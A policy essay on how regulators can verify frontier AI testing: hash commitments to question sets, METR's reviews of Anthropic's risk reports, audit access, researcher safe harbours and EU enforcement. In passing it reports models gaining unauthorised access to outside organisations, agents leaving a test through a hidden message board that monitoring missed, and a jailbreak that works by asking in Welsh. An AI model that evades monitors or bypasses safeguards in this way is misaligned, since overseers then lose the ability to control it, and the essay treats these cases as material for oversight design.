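Replacement sets are expensive, and they may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the regulator should run both sets on the same models for a while. If those models average 60% on the old set and 50% on the new one, the regulator probably has to lower the threshold. Outsiders also see the questions late, perhaps a year after a faulty question helped put a model in the wrong tier.

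**Committing to a test in advance** uses the same hashes as Anthropic's ledger of flaws. For a test with 200 questions, it could work like this:

1. The regulator puts each question in its own file, adds a long random string, and publishes the 200 hashes together with the scoring rule and the threshold.
2. Testers run the test.
3. A public lottery picks ten question numbers. The regulator publishes those ten files, and anyone can check them against the hashes.
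4. The regulator publishes the remaining files when it retires the set.

The random string protects short questions from guessing. The method proves that nobody rewrote the published questions after seeing the results, but not that the questions were sensible or that the testers scored the answers honestly. A dishonest tester could also commit to several tests and reveal only the most convenient one, so the rules should allow only one commitment per test.

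### A hacking test and a biology test

Suppose Halden's model takes over a simulated company network in 2 of 60 attempts. The public learns the scenario, the version tested, the effort allowed, the one-success threshold and the results on each of the three networks. Vetted testers can also read the logs and Halden's prompts. The network layouts stay secret until the regulator retires them.

The sorting works well here because the networks are invented, so an attacker can't learn anything about a real company from a retired layout. The one exception is that an unknown flaw in real software, such as Larder, has to stay secret until there is a patch.

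The biology test is harder to publish. Suppose it has 200 questions that test whether a model could help a novice with laboratory problems in dangerous work. The regulator can publish the general scenario, the number of questions, the qualifications of the people who wrote them, the threshold and the score. It can't safely release the questions even after they are retired, because they may be just as dangerous in ten years. Releasing a random sample carries the same risk.

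It could publish harmless questions in the same format, but these wouldn't show how hard the real ones are. A better check is to let vetted biologists read the full set in a secure room and publish their opinion of its quality. The public still has to take more on trust than with the hacking test.

CAISI already does part of this. It keeps a private set of sensitive biological questions and publishes charts of how often each model answers them and in how much detail. Its report also explains that the test measures compliance and detail, not accuracy. Without that explanation, a reader could mistake a high score for scientific skill. CAISI discloses that its private set of malicious hacking requests contains 30 requests, but it doesn't say how many questions are in the biology set. Publishing that number would help readers judge the uncertainty in the results and would be no use to an attacker.

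### Does any law require a public protocol?

None of the laws described so far requires developers to publish enough about a test for others to repeat it. The EU's AI Act requires standardised protocols but not their publication, and the Code of Practice and the three state laws give the public at most frameworks and summaries. Halden could satisfy the states by writing that it uses outside help to test for hacking skills and that its latest model stayed below its threshold.

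A developer may put a complete protocol in its framework, but no state requires this. At the federal level, the Congressional Research Service notes that NIST's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency either. New York may be able to adopt a binding rule soonest, because its new office can consider additional publication requirements without waiting for the legislature.

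A drafter could close the gap with four clauses:

1. The regulator publishes the protocol, including the threshold, before applying it to anyone.
2. For each model tested, the regulator publishes the version, the number of attempts and the result for every task by the time anyone other than evaluators gets access from outside the company.
3. The regulator commits to each question set by hash and publishes the set on retirement, unless independent experts find that this would be dangerous.
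4. Anyone who withholds other material must give it to the regulator and state whether the reason is contamination, misuse or a trade secret.

The fourth clause allows honest redactions. It also gives the regulator a specific claim to reject if Halden tries to withhold an embarrassing score as a trade secret.

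## Checking developers' claims and enforcing the rules

Even if the regulator publishes the whole protocol, Halden still runs the test and writes up the results. Someone else has to find out whether Halden made 60 attempts or 100, and whether its safeguards work as well as it claims. Evaluators, auditors, outside researchers and regulators can do some of this checking, but so far the most detailed checks have depended on the developer's permission.

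### What METR could see at Anthropic

Anthropic regularly publishes its case that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a long section on misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims that its developer did not intend. The section rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", which would help them do damage unnoticed, and that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely. The section also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, which should not count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

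The evaluation group METR provided an outside opinion in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contains material omitted from the public version. The reviewers did not inspect the company's systems or data, and they call the review "relatively lightweight".

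Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. But they believed this mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

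A regulator should therefore treat the agreement as temporary. If the main reason for thinking a model safe is that it can't do much damage, that reason gets weaker as models become more capable, even if the safeguards stay the same.

The private version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues at METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the full published report would have been too optimistic. The public now knows from METR that the examples exist, but still can't judge how bad they are.

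Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic was examining the review. That is to both organisations' credit, but a veto limits what readers can infer from published reviews, because a company could allow nine mild reviews and block a harsh one without the public seeing the harsh one. A statute should abolish the veto and let the company redact only on listed grounds.

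### Closer access and heavier redactions

METR's next project was much more thorough. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

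METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Across all developers' models, the acceleration was only 1.4 times. METR suggested that the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

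Anthropic has a threshold for AI doubling the pace of progress. In the public version of its August report, it said that AI had sped up progress significantly but had not doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

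The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2. But readers couldn't tell from it how close the company was to its own threshold, and a drafter can't rely on an auditor to object to a sentence that is literally true. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but that they had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. METR published the review and its estimate of the speed-up on the same day, 5 November.

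The public saw little of the evidence behind METR's November assessment. METR was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A statute could follow this model, which at least shows readers where the gaps are. The gaps need not be so large. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot earlier in the year in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their own companies. Except where noted in the report, none of the four redacted anything important to METR's conclusions.

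An evaluator can also get a developer to correct its report. METR (2026) published an original review of Anthropic's February risk report and an updated one that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version. METR promised a further review if the final changes affected its opinion.

In October, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the private material and publish their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early discussions with Hugging Face. These arrangements are voluntary, so Anthropic can still end them, and a developer with more to hide can decline to start one.

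### What an audit needs

An evaluator judges whether a model is dangerous, while an auditor checks whether a company did what a law, a contract or its own policy required. Illinois will require annual audits from 2028, and the companies in the White House accord have promised to hire auditors by the end of 2026, so anyone drafting rules now has almost no record of such audits to learn from. Auditors will need a standard to audit against, enough access to apply it, and independence from the company.

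What a clean audit means depends on the standard the developer is audited against. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a complaint by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, that Anthropic supplemented its Responsible Scaling Policy with a weaker "frontier compliance framework". Calvin objected that the second document has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended it as necessary for flexibility.

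A company may need some room to change its methods, especially when state laws turn its promises into legal duties. But suppose Halden's internal policy requires two senior people to approve every hacking test, while its published framework requires only "appropriate oversight". An auditor working from the framework would probably accept a test that only one engineer had approved. A better standard would have auditors check questions with definite answers, such as whether Halden labelled every run before it started and whether a reviewer read the log of every success.

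**Access** has to include the right to choose which records to inspect. Suppose Halden did 1,000 test runs and claims that a reviewer checked every log, but 50 went unread. An auditor who picks 59 runs at random has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 50. If Halden picks the 59 runs, the chance could be zero. The auditor also needs a complete list of runs from the computing system, because Halden could leave unfavorable runs off a list it writes by hand.

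The two METR reviews show that the type of finding depends heavily on the reviewer's access. Reading one internal document allowed METR to criticise Anthropic's argument, while eleven weeks of interviews and data allowed it to make its own estimate and compare that with the company's. An audit needs the second kind of access even for a fairly modest question, such as whether a company followed its own rules, because a company that broke them is unlikely to say so in a report.

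**Independence** is the hardest to arrange. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest, and Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the same rule. He adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has.

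The reviews published since then are evidence against the charge that the evaluator was protecting its friends, because in them it called the developer's report far from adequate and suggested that the developer had crossed a threshold. The criticism about authority still holds. Amodei compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for finding something embarrassing, and the supervisor can require the bank to fix the problem.

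Strict rules on personal ties would also exclude many people who can test a frontier model, because the field is small and many of its members have worked together. A more practical approach would be to ban financial ties, make personal ones public, and take the choice of auditor away from the company. The regulator could assign an auditor from an approved list, change the assignment every few years, and pay for the work from a levy on developers. Halden could then complain about an auditor but couldn't replace it with a friendlier one.

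### Researchers whom nobody invited

The models have dozens of auditors and evaluators but millions of users, some of whom notice things the professionals missed. Suppose Ana, the researcher who found the Larder flaw by hand, discovers that Halden's coding model refuses to write an exploit when asked in English but writes one when asked in Welsh. She then finds that the same trick works on two other companies' models.

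Ana may have trouble finding anyone to tell. A study of 264 AI vendors found that 36% had no disclosure policy, and only 18% mentioned AI risks. If Halden's policy invites reports of stolen passwords but doesn't mention a model's behaviour, Ana has little idea whether the company wants to hear from her or will treat her as an attacker.

FLARE-AI, the 2026 reporting scheme by Longpre and colleagues, defines flaws broadly enough that it would at least cover what she has found, and a common scheme could let her write one report instead of three. But using a standard form would not protect her when she reports the flaw.

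Halden's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards, so the company could sue Ana or close her account, which would stop her from checking whether its fix works. A prosecutor might also argue that she broke a computer crime law. A safe harbour is a legal promise that people who test in good faith won't face these consequences. A comparison of ten state AI bills found no safe harbour in any of them, and the protection in the EU's Code of Practice covers only evaluators that a developer accepts.

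Developers have a reasonable objection, which is that an attacker caught in the act can claim to be a researcher. The protection should therefore depend on what the person did, and not on their job or stated motives. A workable clause might read:

1. A developer may not sue or ban a person for testing a released model if the person used their own account, stopped once they had shown the flaw, and did not damage a system or keep anybody else's data.
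2. The person must report the flaw to the developer or a coordinator promptly, and may publish it when the disclosure period ends.
3. If the flaw affects several developers, the coordinator passes the report on to all of them.
4. A developer may suspend an account for up to three days while it finds out what happened, but must restore it if the person met the conditions.

Ana meets these conditions if she asks for an exploit against a test program on her own laptop. Someone who used the Welsh trick to break into a hospital would not meet them, even if they reported it the next day.

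A state can promise that its own prosecutors won't charge researchers who test AI models in good faith, but it can't bind federal prosecutors. In 2022 the US Justice Department adopted a policy against charging people for good-faith security research, which helps those who test ordinary software. It is less clear that testing a chatbot for dangerous advice counts as security research, and the department can change its policy. Congress could settle both points by putting the protection into law and specifying that it covers this kind of testing.

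Outside testers are good at finding safeguards that fail, because they try odd things that a company's testers didn't think of. But they usually can't test a version of the model without safeguards, see the developer's logs, or even know that an unreleased model exists.

### The AI Office's powers

A regulator can demand what the others have to ask for. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to act against developers of general-purpose models in several ways:

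- **Request information.** It can demand documents, including test results.
- **Evaluate the model.** If the documents aren't enough, or it suspects a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. The developer has to provide access.
- **Order changes.** It can require a developer to comply with the law or reduce a serious risk, and it can restrict a model's availability on the market, or have it withdrawn or recalled.
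- **Impose fines.** The maximum is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Supplying misleading information or refusing access for an evaluation can bring a fine too.

These powers are strong for a model on sale but weaker for one that a developer uses only inside the company, since the Commission can't recall a model that was never sold. They also do little about a model whose weights are already on thousands of other people's computers.

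The office started by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, three weeks after the powers took effect. They were titled "Simple request for information", which Mätzler, a lawyer, considers misleading. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked leading developers about cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did not name the developers.

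The requests became more pointed after models from two companies broke into other organisations' systems. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the Commission was investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic over a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) adds that both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, which the office judged insufficient before it sent formal requests. Virkkunen said the office was asking about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. One question was whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In late November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on the Commission's questions to both companies about safety incidents.

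Regulators have good reason to seek more than what a company volunteers. According to Mowshowitz, Calvin's complaints include a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its model's attacks on outsiders were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and Amodei agreed that the company could have handled it better. The explanation might still be partly true, but the people reading the letter had no logs to check it against, whereas the AI Office can demand logs.

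### Are 36 people enough?

The office's evaluation unit reportedly has 36 staff. METR's eleven-week assessment at Anthropic took roughly 28 person-weeks and covered one kind of risk. If everyone in the unit spent 46 weeks a year solely on assessments of that size, they could complete about 60. Under the Code, each developer must always assess four specified risks and must generally update the reports on its most capable models every six months. If ten developers have models with systemic risk, checking every risk at every update would take 80 assessments a year, about 20 more than the unit could complete.

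This comparison is rough, because many checks would be quicker and the office can hire outside experts. It suggests that the unit can examine a few cases properly each year but can't routinely verify what every developer reports. The unit would do best to pick some of those cases at random, so that no company can assume it won't be checked, and to keep the rest of its time for incidents and alerts.

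The maximum fine makes even a small chance of being caught matter to a large company. In the earlier example, an incident will cost the company €5 million once others know about it. A company with €50 billion in turnover risks a fine of up to €1.5 billion for hiding the incident, so reporting is cheaper if the chance of discovery is above about one in 300. For Halden, with a turnover of €600 million, the maximum fine is €18 million, and reporting is cheaper only if the chance is above about 22%. These figures assume that the office would impose the full fine, which it may well not do for a first offence. Still, they suggest that an extra inspector in Brussels would do more good than a higher maximum, at least for large companies. In California, where the maximum is $1 million, the legislature would need to add inspectors and raise the maximum.

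The following table takes four statements that Halden might make, each of them wrong in a different way.

| Halden's statement | What is wrong | Who could find out | Who would probably miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The model failed all 60 attempts" | It succeeded once in an earlier batch, which Halden relabelled as debugging | An auditor with the computing system's own list of runs | An evaluator who reads only the final report |
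| "The model can't take over a company network" | Halden followed its written procedure, but the procedure allowed the model too few tokens | An evaluator or regulator that reruns the test with more | An auditor who checks only whether Halden followed the procedure |
| "Customers can't get exploits from the model" | A request in Welsh works | An outside researcher | An auditor, and any evaluator who tests only in English |
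| "Our monitoring catches agents that leave a test" | It missed a hidden message board for two months | An evaluator inside the company with access to raw logs | Outside researchers, and a regulator that sees only what Halden sends |

An employee might know about any of these, which is why the whistleblower sections in the Californian and Illinois laws matter. But Halden's staff may believe the second statement is true, in which case no one would have anything to reveal.

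### Should outside testing be compulsory before release?

All of these checks can come too late. The companion to METR's October review covers models as of 15 July. METR published the October review 97 days after that date, and by then Anthropic's unreleased models had changed. Compulsory testing before release would give the regulator a result while it could still affect the decision to release a model.

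In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out principles for federal legislation. He argues that the size of the risk depends on choices, including whether, when a model looks dangerous, developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back". AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) summarises the main measures: compulsory risk assessments, independent audits, evaluators embedded in the companies, and a government power to block training or releases. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. OpenAI's leaders separately said that laboratories should prove their safety measures before they build smarter systems.

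The plan had a mixed reception, which Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes as chilly outside Anthropic. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a dominant company is shaping regulation to suit itself. He also opposes the lower compute threshold that Anthropic recommends. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* had reported his alternative in September: leaving safety to the developers. He said of the fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

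Whether the plan would protect Anthropic from competition depends on its details. If the wait applies only to models well beyond the best that anyone has, it delays the leading company the most and gives its rivals time to catch up. If it applies to any model much stronger than the company's own last one, a fast-improving start-up would wait as often as Anthropic, with less money to cover its expenses during the wait. Embedded evaluators and full audits would also be a greater burden on a small company, unless they are required only once a model reaches a dangerous tier.

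Anthropic's conduct gives Sacks some support. Before the November essay, a draft bill that the company had shared with Congress leaked. According to Mowshowitz, the bill was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others, and it would have overridden so much state law that passing it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Calvin complained that it seemed to make it extremely hard for the executive branch to block any developer's model, including Anthropic's. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the bill better, but he argued more broadly that Anthropic has repeatedly accepted commercial costs for safety, for example by delaying Mythos and supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular.

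Some people who want much more regulation than Sacks share his distrust. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's first essay in September, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. But he points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and was winning the race its chief executive wanted to slow. He thinks the industry shouldn't be allowed to police itself.

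These objections are mostly about who writes and applies the rules, so they are much weaker against a law under which a regulator sets the test, assigns the evaluators and charges developers according to revenue. Sacks's alternative has the more basic problem that it would leave every company to rule out misalignment in its own models. If METR is right that Anthropic's own report was far from adequate to do this, then even a company that takes the subject unusually seriously has not yet managed it.

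Support for mandatory testing extends beyond the industry. A group of US senators argued for mandatory testing before release in an October 2026 letter, and Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, has proposed a framework for it. A legislator's proposal avoids the charge that a company wrote it for its own benefit, but it still has to specify the test, the threshold and the body that decides. Otherwise, officials would be blocking models on the same kind of informal judgement they used in the summer of 2026. A developer whose model they block should get written reasons and a quick appeal.

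A compulsory test would have caught the second false statement in the table, provided that the regulator chose the budget. It would probably have missed the Welsh trick, and it would certainly miss later changes, such as a customer using better tools. It also delays defenders, who could use a capable model to patch software. Giving vetted defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, reduces that delay but requires a lighter test first.

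The starting date also matters, and this is the best argument for Amodei's waiting period. Suppose Halden finishes a much stronger model on 1 March 2027. A proper test takes 20 business days, so the results arrive at the end of the month. If they are bad, Halden might need two weeks to improve its safeguards and another 20 business days for a second test, which would end in early May. A 60-day wait would expire on 30 April, before the second test ended, while a 90-day wait would last until 30 May. If the law required testing only before release, Halden could start using the model to develop its successor on 1 March and leave both untested until the autumn.
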